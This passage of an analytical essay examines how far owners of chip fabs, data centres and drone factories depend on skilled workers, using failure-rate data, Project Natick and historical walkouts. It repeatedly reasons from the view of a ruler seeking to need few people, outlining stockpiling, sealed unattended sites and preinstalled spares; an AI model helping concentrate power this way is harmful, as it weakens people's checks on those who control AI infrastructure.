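A chip factory, or fab, needs so many people partly because it never closes. Micron plans one daytime shift and four overlapping shifts of 11.5 hours. Turning a silicon wafer into chips takes hundreds of steps. Process engineers choose the temperatures, gas flows and other settings for each step, and investigate when too many chips are faulty. Equipment technicians maintain and repair the machines. According to NIST, Micron's apprenticeship programme in Idaho also trains manufacturing and laboratory technicians.

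If process engineers refused to work, the machines could keep running on their existing settings for some time, but faults that nobody understood would probably accumulate. If equipment technicians refused, output would fall as individual machines broke down. Neither group could easily do the other's job, so an owner would need substitutes for both.

Many of the machines also need service engineers from the companies that made them, such as the Dutch firm ASML, whose machines print circuit patterns on wafers. These engineers may spend their working lives inside a customer's fab without being counted as its staff. The CHIPS Program Office includes suppliers' service contracts among the costs of running a fab.

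Micron could bring some other supplies under its own control. It plans four gas yards to separate oxygen, argon and nitrogen from the air, because this is more efficient than trucking them in. A strike by truck drivers would then disrupt the supply of those gases less, but a refusal to work by the people who run the gas yards would disrupt it more. Eight other buildings would store specialised chemicals and gases, and these stores would need refilling. Every machine also needs spare parts.

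Evertiq's *TSMC vows to bring 4,500 direct jobs to Arizona* reported an early forecast that two planned fabs would create 10,000 high-tech jobs, 4,500 of them at TSMC itself. By that forecast, counting only TSMC's employees would leave out more than half of the high-tech workforce.

The 300 construction workers left on Micron's finished campus would adapt it for each new generation of memory chips. This renewal dependency recurs so often that it is almost permanent. Some of the original builders may also be hard to replace. In 2023, TSMC sent extra workers from Taiwan to speed up work on its Arizona factory (*Taiwanese chip firm sends more workers to speed up construction*, Construction Briefing, 2023).

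An owner who already has enough chips does not need a fab's workers for the time being. The Abilene site will hold up to 400,000 Nvidia chips (Molinari, 2026, *La febbre per il data center più grande del mondo*). Once installed, those chips would keep running even if every employee of the fab that made them resigned.

The owner of a stock of chips needs fab workers again when they want replacements. Dwarkesh's essay assumes that chips are replaced every three years, mainly because better ones make them uncompetitive, so an owner with no serious rivals could wait longer. A fab owner depends on thousands of people every day, while someone who owns only chips depends on them indirectly, once every few years. In the short run, a large stock of chips would therefore be more useful than a factory to a ruler who wanted to need as few people as possible. When the stock ran out, though, the ruler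 would depend on whoever controlled the factory.

### Drones and drone factories

The weapons company Anduril makes an autonomous combat drone called Fury at Arsenal-1, its factory in Ohio. WYSU's *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (2026) reports that Anduril finished the first Fury there in July 2026, while the main building was still incomplete, and that the site should have 4,000 jobs by 2035. Dayton Daily News' *Anduril in Ohio* counted about 50 workers at the start of 2026, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026) reports that Anduril expects 250 by the end of the year.

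Each early worker may have more leverage than each of the thousands who follow. About 30 people started production of Anduril's Fury, according to Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026). At first, each technician follows an aircraft through all 22 workstations, and John Malone, who runs production, said these technicians basically know how to build the whole aircraft. As output grows, technicians will specialise in one or two stations and eventually in just one, when they will need to know only two and a half days' worth of work. If ten of the first 30 technicians left, Anduril would lose a third of the people who understood the whole process, whereas colleagues could probably train replacements for ten of 4,000 specialists within weeks.

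Anduril has also reduced its dependence on specialists outside the factory. It chose aluminium instead of titanium for the airframe, uses common commercial components where it can, and avoids castings and forgings that are hard to make. When workers had trouble applying one adhesive, the company began to redesign the product to eliminate it.

Drones also need people after they leave the factory. In 2011 the US Air Force said that keeping one Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft, in the air for 24 hours took at least 168 people, including pilots, maintainers and analysts who studied its video. Flying is a small part of the work. Filling one seat every hour of the week takes just over four people working 40 hours each, so a pilot's seat and a camera operator's seat take about nine, or perhaps twenty after allowing for leave and training. Software that flew the aircraft perfectly would leave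 most of the other jobs in place.

Software that interpreted the video could replace many more people, and it might arrive sooner than a robot that can repair an engine. Maintainers would then make up a growing share of the remaining staff. Newer aircraft such as Fury, which can scout ahead of crewed jets and fire missiles, don't need a pilot at the controls but still need someone to prepare and repair them. Fury's simple design may make repairs easier, although Anduril's stated aim was to make it cheap to produce.

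But an owner might not need to keep drones in the air all the time. A government that watches a border around the clock needs crews on every shift, while a ruler who mainly wants to deter an uprising could keep most of the fleet in hangars, where it would need far fewer people. The grounded drones would still be a deterrent if the public believed they could take off.

Finished drones can be stockpiled, like finished chips. Arsenal-1 could make 150 Furys a year on three shifts, so four years at full capacity would produce 600. If the owner then lost 60 a year, the fleet would last ten years without new production. In a war, the owner might lose 60 in a week. Factory workers' leverage over a ruler with a large fleet may therefore depend more on losses to foreign enemies than on anything the workers do.

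### Promised and counted jobs

The table brings together figures for these and two other data centres. The builder figures are peaks unless the table describes them otherwise.

| Site | Date of figures | Builders | Operators | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate data centre, Abilene | August 2026 | 9,000 construction jobs, company figure | 1,000 promised | Texas Public Radio |
| Meta data centre, Louisiana | July 2026 | About 5,000 | About 500 promised | Quartz |
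| Microsoft data centre, La Porte, Indiana | July 2026 | 2,000 | Up to 600 promised | Quartz |
| Microsoft data centres, all of Texas | 2025 | 2,892 forecast for new sites | 325 counted at existing sites | Gizmodo |
| Micron, New York, one fab | June 2025 | 4,200 forecast | At least 2,000 promised | CHIPS Program Office |
| Micron, New York, four finished fabs | June 2025 | 300 forecast to remain | 9,005 promised | CHIPS Program Office |
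| TSMC fabs, Arizona | 2024 for builders; undated for operators | Over 20,000 forecast, accumulated over five years | Over 3,500 counted | CHIPS for America; City of Phoenix |
| Vogtle reactors 3 and 4, Georgia | Builders: after completion; operators: forecast before it | Over 9,000 counted | 800 promised | Georgia Power; U.S. Department of Energy |
| Anduril drone factory, Ohio | January and July 2026 | – | About 50 counted; 4,000 promised by 2035 | Dayton Daily News; WYSU |

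Even among data centres the ratio varies, from about three builders per operator at La Porte to ten in Louisiana. Some of this variation must come from which workers the companies count. A total that includes contractors and guards will be higher than one limited to the company's own technicians.

### What automation has replaced so far

Some factories can run for long periods with nobody on the floor. They are called dark factories because machines can work with the lights off. Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, has had production lines since 2001 on which robots make other robots. The company has said that these lines can run for up to 30 days without supervision, but people still design the robots, arrange the supply of parts and repair the lines.

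Anduril chose the opposite approach. Its Fury line has few robots and little permanent tooling. Malone, who used to work at Tesla, told Breaking Defense that Tesla's attempt to automate everything had threatened the launch of its Model 3, and that the company ended up building cars in a tent in the car park. He has an interest in defending a factory with so few robots, but his account shows that more automation can slow production when a product is new.

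Anduril expects to add robots later, perhaps for painting, assembling smaller parts and moving aircraft between stations. Its first workers will help decide which tasks to automate. Their tacit knowledge gives them leverage, and they lose some of that leverage when they explain what they know to the people who design the automation. They might not notice this, since improving a production line is an ordinary part of a good technician's job.

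Many jobs can remain in a chip fab after a company has automated an important task. In large modern fabs, vehicles on overhead tracks carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, so nobody has to push them on trolleys. TSMC's first Arizona fab still employed 3,000 people. Much of the remaining work is maintenance, fault-finding and changes to the process, which are less regular than moving a box along a track.

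Data centres already use sensors for much of their monitoring, and some operators have tried four-legged robots that patrol the halls and take readings. These robots can find an overheating cabinet, but a person normally has to fix it. A robot could plausibly replace standard server modules, because the work is repetitive, especially in a building designed for robots. Working out why a backup generator won't start is much harder, because the cause could be in the fuel, the battery or the control software. Claims about maintenance robots come mostly from the companies that make or use them, and you can't tell from a successful demonstration how often a person has to step in. Independent counts of staff before and after a site introduces robots would be better evidence.

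Construction may become easier to automate if more of it moves indoors. Dwarkesh's essay compares building a data centre today to assembling a car in a driveway from parts made in several countries. It suggests that factories could instead ship complete computing halls, with the wiring and cooling already installed, which would replace much of the 18 months of work on site. Factory workers would still build the halls, but they would do the same tasks every week in one place. They could organise more easily than scattered construction crews, though their work would also be easier for the owner to automate.

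### Why headcounts are a poor measure of leverage

Suppose a data centre can run unattended for three months. Its owner could replace 290 of the 300 operators in that time, but would need a year to replace the ten who understand the control system. In the model from the previous section, the owner loses nothing if the 290 walk out, but loses nine months of whatever output depends on the control system if the other ten do. These numbers are invented, but real training times differ by even more.

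An American electrician's apprenticeship takes four to five years, according to CSIS. Oracle's planned course for data centre technicians in New Mexico takes 12 weeks and requires no college degree. These figures are only a rough guide to how long it takes to replace a worker, because an owner can often hire someone who is already trained, and a short course doesn't produce an experienced technician. In a 2024 survey cited by Quartz, 51 per cent of data centre operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, and the most common skills gaps were in junior and mid-level operations.

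High turnover is a sign that employers can replace individual workers. Quartz cites research on boomtowns in the western United States, where turnover among construction workers reached 100 to 200 per cent a year. A project that replaces its whole workforce once or twice a year and still gets finished does not depend much on any one worker, though replacing everyone at once would be harder.

A shortage of skilled tradespeople will probably add to the difficulty. CSIS estimates that the United States will need between 63,000 and 140,000 extra skilled workers by 2030, depending on how fast AI grows. Roughly a fifth to a quarter of construction workers are 55 or older. Training more people is slow, partly because teaching pays less than working in the trade. Electricians with data centre experience may earn $80,000 to $120,000 a year, while instructors often earn $50,000 to $70,000.

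Dwarkesh's essay uses a cruder method and gets a larger number. It scales up from the more than 5,000 people at the 1.2-gigawatt Abilene site and calculates that 100 gigawatts would take 417,000 people. This assumes that all the sites are under construction at once and that builders become no more efficient, which the essay calls naive. The essay says the United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers, and expects higher pay to draw enough of them to data centres over the next few years.

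This already seems to be happening in Abilene. Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that electricians there have been leaving for data centre sites that pay at least three times as much. The article also says 349,000 new workers are needed in 2026, but that figure covers all US construction, not just work for AI. One Abilene housebuilder told The Texas Tribune that houses now took him two months longer to build than before the data centres came.

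The labour shortage seems to give workers more power over housebuilders than over data centre owners. CSIS notes that labour is a fairly small part of a data centre's cost, while leaving one idle for lack of electricians can tie up hundreds of millions of dollars. Its owner can therefore afford to triple wages and take workers from other industries. A wealthy ruler could do the same, so a power base may be able to replace workers much faster than the national shortage implies. Electricians can still get high pay from such an owner, but they would find it much harder to get a say in how the owner uses the building, because another electrician may take the money without asking for one.

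The owner has fewer alternatives when only one company has the missing skill. Tripling a technician's pay doesn't help much if the only people who can repair a machine work for its manufacturer, and the manufacturer's government has told them to stay home. A ruler could force local technicians to work, but not engineers in another country. On-site headcounts usually omit these engineers, although a fab may be harder to run without them than without several hundred of its own employees.

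## How long equipment keeps working without repair or replacement

AI chips could probably work for years without repair, but the power and cooling they need might stop much sooner. If so, chipmakers who refused to sell an owner more chips would do little harm for years, while the people who repair the power supply could gain leverage at the first serious fault. Engineers have published a good deal about how often chips fail in fully staffed data centres, but there is much less evidence about equipment that nobody maintains.

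### Measured failure rates

The best-known record comes from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 language model on up to 16,384 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of them, for example to upgrade firmware, and the other 419 were unexpected, nearly eight a day. The paper attributes 148 of the unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs and gives this as 30.1 per cent, but 148 is 35 per cent of 419. The count is more likely to be right, because the counts for all causes add up to 419, while the printed percentages add up to only 95. With the corrected figure, GPU problems of all kinds caused 64 per cent of the unexpected interruptions, instead of the published 58.7.

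A training run of this kind can be interrupted without a chip failing permanently. Thousands of GPUs work in step, so a fault in one can stop them all until the software restarts from a saved copy of the model. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times, or once every 18 days on average, and automation handled the other interruptions. But software can only move work away from a broken server, not replace the broken part, so the 18-day average is a poor guide to how long the cluster would last without technicians.

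News reports have nevertheless treated this record as a measure of how often chips fail permanently. AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* (2025) reported that a Meta study had found an annual failure rate of 9 per cent. Duffy's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* cites David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, as saying that about 9 per cent of GPUs fail in a year. We get the same figure if we divide the 220 interruptions caused by faulty GPUs or their main memory by the 16,384 GPUs, then scale up from 54 days to a year. If the reported figure came from this calculation, it measures interruptions, and Meta probably had to replace a smaller share of its chips.

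Meta has since reduced the rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a job with about 32,000 GPUs. The rate for Llama 3 was about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. Larger clusters still fail more often, and Salpekar and colleagues estimate that one with 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. To deal with this, they divided the GPUs into groups, so that a fault stops one group while the others keep running.

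A few faults took people much longer to deal with than the rest. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven servers that had produced wrong or impossible numbers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. A data centre without experts might keep running after such a fault but produce bad results.

Many other GPU faults need only a restart. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs in late 2025. The cluster had 17 failures in 55 days. Ten were GPU faults, equivalent to 13 faults per 100 GPUs a year. For every type of GPU fault among the ten, Nvidia recommends restarting the program, resetting the GPU or rebooting the machine. A fleet can therefore have a high rate of faults and still use few spare chips.

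Much older chips can also run for a year with few replacements. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running 128 second-hand Nvidia V100 GPUs, a model introduced in 2017. Of 58 incidents, 50 were fixed without new parts, usually by restarting a service or rebooting a machine. The other eight required replacing five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. The paper reports this as an annual device failure rate of 6.25 per cent, but the rate for GPUs alone was below 1 per cent. The operators had stress-tested the GPUs and sorted them by quality beforehand, so an unselected batch might do worse.

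Some fleets have needed far more repair. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, and that the vendor had to repair many of the failures. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved only 22.7 per cent of failures. Some of the other failures may have been software faults, which would not have required replacement parts.

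Companies could resolve much of the uncertainty about how long chips last by publishing how many they replace. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta tracks how often it swaps hardware separately from how often training fails. The swap rate is the better guide to how long a stock of spares would last. But operators often keep such figures secret. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) tested a system for predicting failures on more than 10,000 GPUs, but could not report what share of failures the system caught because the total number of failures was confidential.

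### Who presses the reset button

Resetting a faulty GPU takes no spare parts, but a person or an automated system has to start the reset. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of operation at Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs. Several common faults there needed an engineer to reset a GPU or reboot a machine. One memory error continued for 17 days because no monitoring had prompted a reset. Each machine was available 99.5 per cent of the time on average, but engineers were on hand throughout.

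Software is taking over the work of diagnosing and resetting failed machines. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a platform with roughly 1,700 to 2,100 AI chips that recovered from 43 per cent of hardware failures without human intervention in March 2025, and from 98 per cent by July. The hardware was new and its engineers were still learning how it failed, which probably left unusual room for improvement. Even so, the owner's ongoing dependence on people to diagnose and reset machines may end well before its dependence on people to replace parts.

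### Physical life, accounting life and obsolescence

Estimates of how long an AI chip lasts range from two years to ten, partly because people define "last" differently. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks beyond repair. Its accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads its cost. It becomes obsolete when newer chips are so much better that using it no longer makes sense, even if it still works.

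The dispute over two-year and six-year lives is largely about accounting. A company that buys a server for $60,000 reports an expense of $10,000 a year if it spreads the cost over six years, but $30,000 a year, and a lower profit, if it spreads the cost over two. Cloud companies had typically assumed about six years. AFP reports that the investor Michael Burry and Mihir Kshirsagar, of Princeton University, think two or three is realistic, while Nvidia defends four to six. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports Burry's estimate that large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

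Kshirsagar's argument combines wear with obsolescence, and the evidence for obsolescence is stronger. Gil Luria, an analyst at the financial firm D.A. Davidson, told AFP that chips lose 85 to 90 per cent of their market value within three to four years at the current pace of new releases, and that some AI chips burn out because they run so hot. A fall in price matters to a company that has borrowed against its chips, but it does not reduce the number of calculations the chips can do.

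Some old chips are still in use. Nvidia's finance chief said in late 2025 that GPUs the company had shipped six years earlier were running at full utilisation, and Ma reports the same of Google's own AI chips after seven to eight years. However, Nvidia has an interest in making its products look durable, and full utilisation of the remaining chips doesn't show how many of the original batch have failed.

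Duffy's experts separate the lifetimes more clearly. Tim DeStefano, of Georgetown University, expects AI chips to break down after five to ten years but to be worth using for only three to five. Bader thinks a GPU can be used to train AI models for 18 to 24 months and then for about five more years of inference (running a finished model to answer queries or carry out tasks). No published fleet records support these estimates.

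A ruler could ignore accounting life, since nobody would require them to report a profit. Obsolescence would matter only if the old chips could no longer do the work. Ma cites analysts at the research firm Alpine Macro, who argue that a larger number of old chips can often substitute for the newest ones in inference. They also say software has made Nvidia's five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first. An owner with good software engineers, or AI that could do their job, might therefore get more work from the same chips for several years without help from chipmakers.

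### How long a fleet and its spares would last

A simple reliability model gives a sense of scale. If chips fail at a constant rate of λ per working chip per year, the share still working after *t* years is

*e*^(−λ*t*).

At a failure rate of 3 per cent a year, 86 per cent of the chips survive for five years, because *e*^(−0.03 × 5) = 0.86. At 9 per cent a year, 64 per cent survive.

Spares delay the decline. Suppose the owner has spares equal to 20 per cent of the fleet and replaces each chip as it fails. If 9 per cent of chips fail each year, the spares last 0.20 / 0.09 = 2.2 years, and the owner loses no output until then. The last row of the table uses a failure rate of 24 per cent a year, which is IBM's lower monthly figure multiplied by 12. This is pessimistic because IBM's figure covers hardware in general and includes faults that a vendor could repair.

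| Failures per year | Chips working after five years, without spares | How long 20% spares last | Time until half the chips have failed, without spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 6.7 years | 23 years |
| 9% | 64% | 2.2 years | 7.7 years |
| 24% | 30% | 10 months | 2.9 years |

An owner whose supplier stops selling at the start would therefore have between ten months and nearly seven years to find another supplier before losing any output.

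The owner would still need technicians to fit the spares, unless they were installed at the outset. Some of the extra chips would then fail while running, but this makes little difference. At a failure rate of 9 per cent a year, a fleet that starts with 20 per cent more chips than it needs falls below the required number after 2.0 years, compared with 2.2 years if the extra chips are stored and fitted as needed. Nobody would need to touch the chips during those two years, though electricity and cooling would cost a little more. Cui and colleagues estimate that large jobs on systems like Delta need 5 to 20 per cent extra capacity anyway, but this covers machines waiting for repair and would eventually run out if nothing were repaired.

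The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful over long periods. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analysed the Titan supercomputer, which ran for nearly seven years until 2019. Of 19,319 GPUs in its older batch, 4,220 failed in ways that often led to replacement. If every GPU had run for seven years, the failure rate would be about 3.5 per cent a year. The true rate must have been higher, because many of the older GPUs served for less time after the operators began installing more than 10,000 newer ones in 2016.

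Titan's failures were also bunched, peaking at about three and a half years. An owner who projected the failure rate from the first two years forward would have bought too few spares. Chips from one batch can share a weakness, as Titan's did in a component on the circuit board, and may then fail at about the same time. Titan's GPUs were older designs, so the timing may not apply to today's chips, but any fleet bought in one large order runs a similar risk.

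### Why chips may not set the limit

A data centre that loses a tenth of its chips can still do about nine tenths of its work, at least if the work is inference, but one that loses its only power supply stops. Reliability engineers say components are in parallel if the others carry on when one fails, and in series if the failure of any one stops the whole system. Chips are mostly in parallel with one another, while power and cooling are in series with all of them.

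Suppose, for illustration, that power and cooling each have a 20 per cent chance every year of a stoppage that nobody is there to fix. The chance that both are still running after one year is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent. After three years it is 0.64³, or about 26 per cent. At a 9 per cent failure rate, 76 per cent of the chips would still work by then, but there is a three-in-four chance that power, cooling or both would have stopped.

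Backup equipment improves these odds. If the owner installs two independent power systems and two independent cooling systems, each with the same 20 per cent annual risk of failure, the chance that at least one of each still works after three years rises from 26 to 58 per cent. Real backups are seldom fully independent, though. Two generators may use the same fuel supply, and one software error can affect both cooling systems. Backups also need testing, because one that has failed unnoticed gives no protection.

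Delta's outages support the distinction between chips and the systems they share. Delta had eight system-wide outages during the study. Cui and colleagues attribute three to the network, two to the file system, two to maintenance and one to power fluctuations caused by a tornado. The tens of thousands of GPU errors recorded on Delta caused none of them.

Cooling caused just 2 of the 678 unexpected interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues list, but people were maintaining the cooling system throughout. The low failure rate may reflect good maintenance, and it doesn't show how long the pumps would run without mechanics. The 20 per cent in the illustration could therefore be far too high or far too low, and it would differ between a site on a large grid and one that generates its own electricity.

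The model covers only faults that nobody repairs, so it also leaves out the people who keep fuel or grid power coming. A gas-fired plant in perfect condition still stops when its fuel runs out. A power base could therefore run unattended for only days, even if every machine in it would last for years.

### Project Natick

Microsoft's Project Natick is the closest published test of a data centre with nobody inside. In June 2018, Microsoft lowered a sealed steel cylinder about 36 metres to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands. According to Microsoft, the cylinder was 12.2 metres long and held 864 standard servers. Dry nitrogen replaced the air inside, and the surrounding sea provided steady cooling. Microsoft planned to run it for up to five years without maintenance but retrieved it in July 2020, after just over two years.

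Microsoft's underwater servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land. TechRadar's *Goodbye Natick* reports that six of 855 servers failed under water (0.7 per cent) and eight of 135 failed on land (5.9 per cent). Microsoft's page instead gives a total of 864 underwater servers, and an earlier TechRadar article, *Microsoft's deep sea experiment just revealed some very shocking server data*, gives eight failures under water, though six fits the one-eighth ratio better. Because there were so few failures, the land servers could easily have failed at five or twelve times the underwater rate in another trial.

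Microsoft suspects that the servers lasted longer mainly because nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen and because nobody was there to bump and jostle the components. The experiment changed both things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. If staff do cause some faults by jostling components, failure rates from staffed data centres slightly overstate how fast servers would fail after the staff left.

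Six failures in two years is about 0.3 per cent of the servers a year. At that rate, spares equal to 20 per cent of the fleet would keep it running for 60 years, which is not believable for any computer. Two years was too short to see the servers wear out, and Microsoft expected them to last about five. They were also general-purpose machines, and the whole cylinder drew 240 kilowatts. The 1.2-gigawatt Abilene data centre described earlier is 5,000 times as large, and its chips run much hotter.

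Natick's servers ran with nobody in the room, but they still depended on people elsewhere. Their electricity came from the Orkney grid, which its operators had to keep running. If the grid had failed permanently a week after installation, the servers would have stopped, however reliable they were. Microsoft's team monitored the servers from land, using AI to look for signs of failure. A local marine company helped to place, maintain and retrieve the cylinder, work that required a barge, winches, robots and unusually calm seas.

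In Project Natick, Microsoft took failed servers offline and left them in place. An owner with preinstalled spares could do the same. Microsoft planned to raise the cylinder every five years, fill it with new computers and put it back, for a total life of at least 20 years. This would have ended the ongoing need for server technicians inside the data center, but people would still have had to make and load new computers every five years.

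Microsoft has not adopted the design. Noelle Walsh, who ran its cloud operations, confirmed in an interview for DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* that the project had worked but that the company was not building undersea data centres. ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* points to the difficulty of reaching equipment under water, though it also describes a Chinese project to submerge 100 units off the coast of Sanya. A company that can hire technicians cheaply has little reason to accept this difficulty. A ruler who distrusted technicians might accept it, or could instead fill a building on land with nitrogen and seal it, since a failed power connection would be easier to reach there than under water.

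### How often equipment needs renewal

Spare parts and good design delay replacement, but equipment eventually wears out even if it never fails early. If equipment lasts *L* years and the owner spreads its replacement evenly, the owner must replace 1/*L* of it each year. If chips last five years, a site like Abilene, with up to 400,000 of them, would need up to 80,000 new ones a year. If buildings last thirty years, an owner with thirty of them would need to rebuild one a year.

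Each building would last through six sets of chips. On a smaller scale, Natick's cylinder would have lasted through four sets of computers.

These averages don't show the timing of purchases, which affects how much leverage chipmakers have at any given time. An owner who buys all 400,000 chips in one year may need no more for five years and then have to replace nearly all of them at once. Chipmakers would have almost no leverage during those five years but could have a great deal when they end. An owner who buys 80,000 chips every year always needs the chipmakers, but a refusal to sell does less damage at first. After one year without deliveries, the fleet is still at 80 per cent of its former size, and after two years it is at 60 per cent.

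Companies have commercial reasons to spread their purchases over time. Duffy reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had begun spacing out its investments so that its chips would not all become obsolete together. But much of the world's AI hardware was installed during the very fast construction of the last few years, so a large share of it will also grow old within the same few years.

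A ruler who started with twice the computing power they needed could do without chipmakers until half of it had failed. That would take 7.7 years at a constant failure rate of 9 per cent a year, or 23 years at 3 per cent, if power and cooling kept working.

### Keeping equipment working and keeping up with rivals

The discussion so far assumes that the owner's computing needs stay constant, which is reasonable only for a ruler without serious rivals. Chips that could help such a ruler administer and police a population in the first year can still do so in the sixth.

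A ruler with rivals has to expand the fleet as well as replace what breaks. Suppose the ruler has 100,000 chips, replaces 20,000 a year, and faces a rival whose fleet grows by 20 per cent a year. To match that growth, the ruler needs 40,000 chips from the builders in the first year, twice as many as for replacement alone. If the rival doubles its fleet each year, the ruler needs 120,000, or six times as many as for replacement alone. A fleet that has been growing for some time would need slightly fewer, because most of its chips would be too new to need replacing.

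Better chips put even more pressure on the ruler than larger fleets do. AFP reports that less than a year after launching its Blackwell chips, Nvidia announced a successor, Rubin, with 7.5 times the performance. Suppose the ruler keeps 100,000 of the older chips and a rival replaces its own 100,000 with the new ones. The ruler would then have 13 per cent of the rival's computing power, even if none of its chips had failed. At a failure rate of 9 per cent a year and with no repairs, breakdowns alone would take about 22 years to reduce a fleet's output to 13 per cent of its original level.

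Nvidia's multiple is a manufacturer's figure and won't hold for every task. A rival would also need time to install so many chips and electricity to run them. Computing power is only one part of military strength, so a ruler with 13 per cent of a rival's computing power but a large fleet of working drones might still deter an invasion. But even if a new generation of chips had only a twofold advantage in practice, the ruler would fall behind faster through obsolescence than through wear.

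Rivalry therefore gives the most leverage to those who can build the newest chips. If the race ended, through victory or an agreement to limit new chips, they would lose much of that leverage. The owner would go back to replacing a fifth of the stock each year, or could rely on spares for a while and replace nothing.

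## What happened when skilled staff left working equipment

Failure rates show how long equipment might run without its operators, but not how long an owner would take to replace those operators. The best evidence on replacement comes from times when skilled staff walked out, lost their jobs or were called home by a foreign government. Seven well-known cases can serve as natural experiments, because comparing output before and after the departures gives some idea of how much the missing people mattered. The comparisons are imperfect, since a war, boycott or revolution often came at about the same time and would have reduced output even if everyone had stayed.

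### The Suez Canal pilots, 1956

Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company in July 1956. The company's pilots, most of them foreigners, boarded each ship to guide it through the 103-mile canal. In mid-September, 93 of them walked out together and left the country. Time reported that Egypt had 65 pilots left, only 33 of them experienced on the canal. Egypt had lost 59 per cent of its pilots, and nearly three quarters of its experienced ones if all 93 were experienced.

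Weekly traffic barely changed after the pilots walked out. Time counted 301 ships in the week after the walkout and 2,432 in the full eight weeks since Egypt had seized the canal, so the average over the seven weeks before the walkout was about 304 a week. The Egyptians cut the daily convoys from three to two for a few days, then went back to three. The work was a little easier because some French and British ships were sailing around Africa instead.

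At first Egypt managed by working its remaining pilots very hard. When Ibrahim el Shiaty took an Italian supertanker through with Time's correspondent on board, it was his third full-length trip in five days, and he had another ship at dawn. He was one of only seven available pilots whom the old company would have considered qualified for big ships. Egypt had to keep up this pace only until help arrived. Sixty more Egyptians were due to start after a month's training, and 50 to 60 volunteers from several countries were learning on the job. Shiaty taught one of them, a former pilot on Germany's Kiel Canal, during the supertanker's voyage. A few people with the necessary tacit knowledge could therefore pass it on while they worked.

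The canal ran without the pilots who had left for about six weeks, starting in perfect weather. Insurers raised their rates for the canal by 150 per cent, evidently because they thought an accident was more likely. Then Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt, which sank ships in the canal. Imperial War Museums says the canal was closed for five months, but the loss of pilots did not cause the closure.

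The pilots did not get their jobs back. In June 1957 a British minister said he had not heard of any British pilot seeking or being offered work with the Egyptian canal authority, according to Hansard (1957), the record of debates in Parliament. A year later, in Hansard (1958), the MP Emrys Hughes said that more ships were using the canal than before the pilots left. He also accused a senior minister of instigating the walkout. If the minister did instigate it, the walkout helped Egypt instead, because it gave Egypt a chance to show that it could run the canal without those pilots.

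### US air traffic controllers, 1981

In August 1981, about 11,400 of the 17,272 air traffic controllers in the United States (66 per cent) went on strike for higher pay and a shorter working week. *Air Traffic Control System*, an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, found that the system could still handle 75 to 83 per cent of the airline traffic scheduled before the strike.

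h2g2's *The 1981 US Air Traffic Controllers Strike*, an article in a user-written encyclopedia, says that only about half of scheduled flights took off at first. Around 3,000 supervisors and 900 military controllers joined the controllers who had stayed, and they were ready to work 60 hours a week. Together they numbered about 9,800, or 57 per cent of the original workforce. If all of them had worked 60 hours instead of 40, they would have supplied 85 per cent of the usual hours, which is close to the capacity that the NTSB found. The government also limited how many aircraft could enter the system at once, so that the smaller crews could cope.

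President Reagan gave the strikers 48 hours to return and then fired the 11,345 who did not, according to ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981*. Their union lost its right to represent controllers that October. Connecticut Public's *1981 Strike Leaves Legacy for American Workers* (2006) says the dispute redefined labour relations in America, so the defeat also mattered to many workers outside air traffic control.

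The NTSB concluded that the government had not compromised basic procedures in order to keep aircraft flying. But the board did its research in August and September 1981, too early to see what years of understaffing might do.

The government restored most of the traffic within months, but took about eleven years to rebuild the workforce. The aviation blog Jetwhine (2026) quotes testimony by a Federal Aviation Administration official that the workforce was fully staffed again by 1992, after almost 28,000 people had entered the agency's screening programme. An employer can be short of staff for a decade without its former staff gaining any leverage, as long as enough of the work gets done. By 1986 the strikers also faced opposition from the controllers then at work, who were against rehiring those who had lost their jobs, according to GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1986), a survey by Congress's audit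 office.

### Iran's oil workers, 1978–79

Iran's oil workers had far more effect. They made up only about 2.3 per cent of the country's workers, or 4.5 per cent including subcontractors, according to Weekly Worker's *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*. In autumn 1978, 37,000 of them went on strike against the Shah's government. Time's *A grim week of strikes, slowdowns and lingering discontent* reported that output initially fell from 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, which cost the government roughly $60 million a day.

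The company had just begun restoring normal output when workers slowed down again in December. The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported that this immediately cut production by 2 million barrels a day, a third of the normal level. So the workers could return, recover some of their wages and still repeat the threat. The government never found enough substitutes to run the fields. Exports had stopped by the end of the year. The Shah left the country in January 1979, and his government fell in February.

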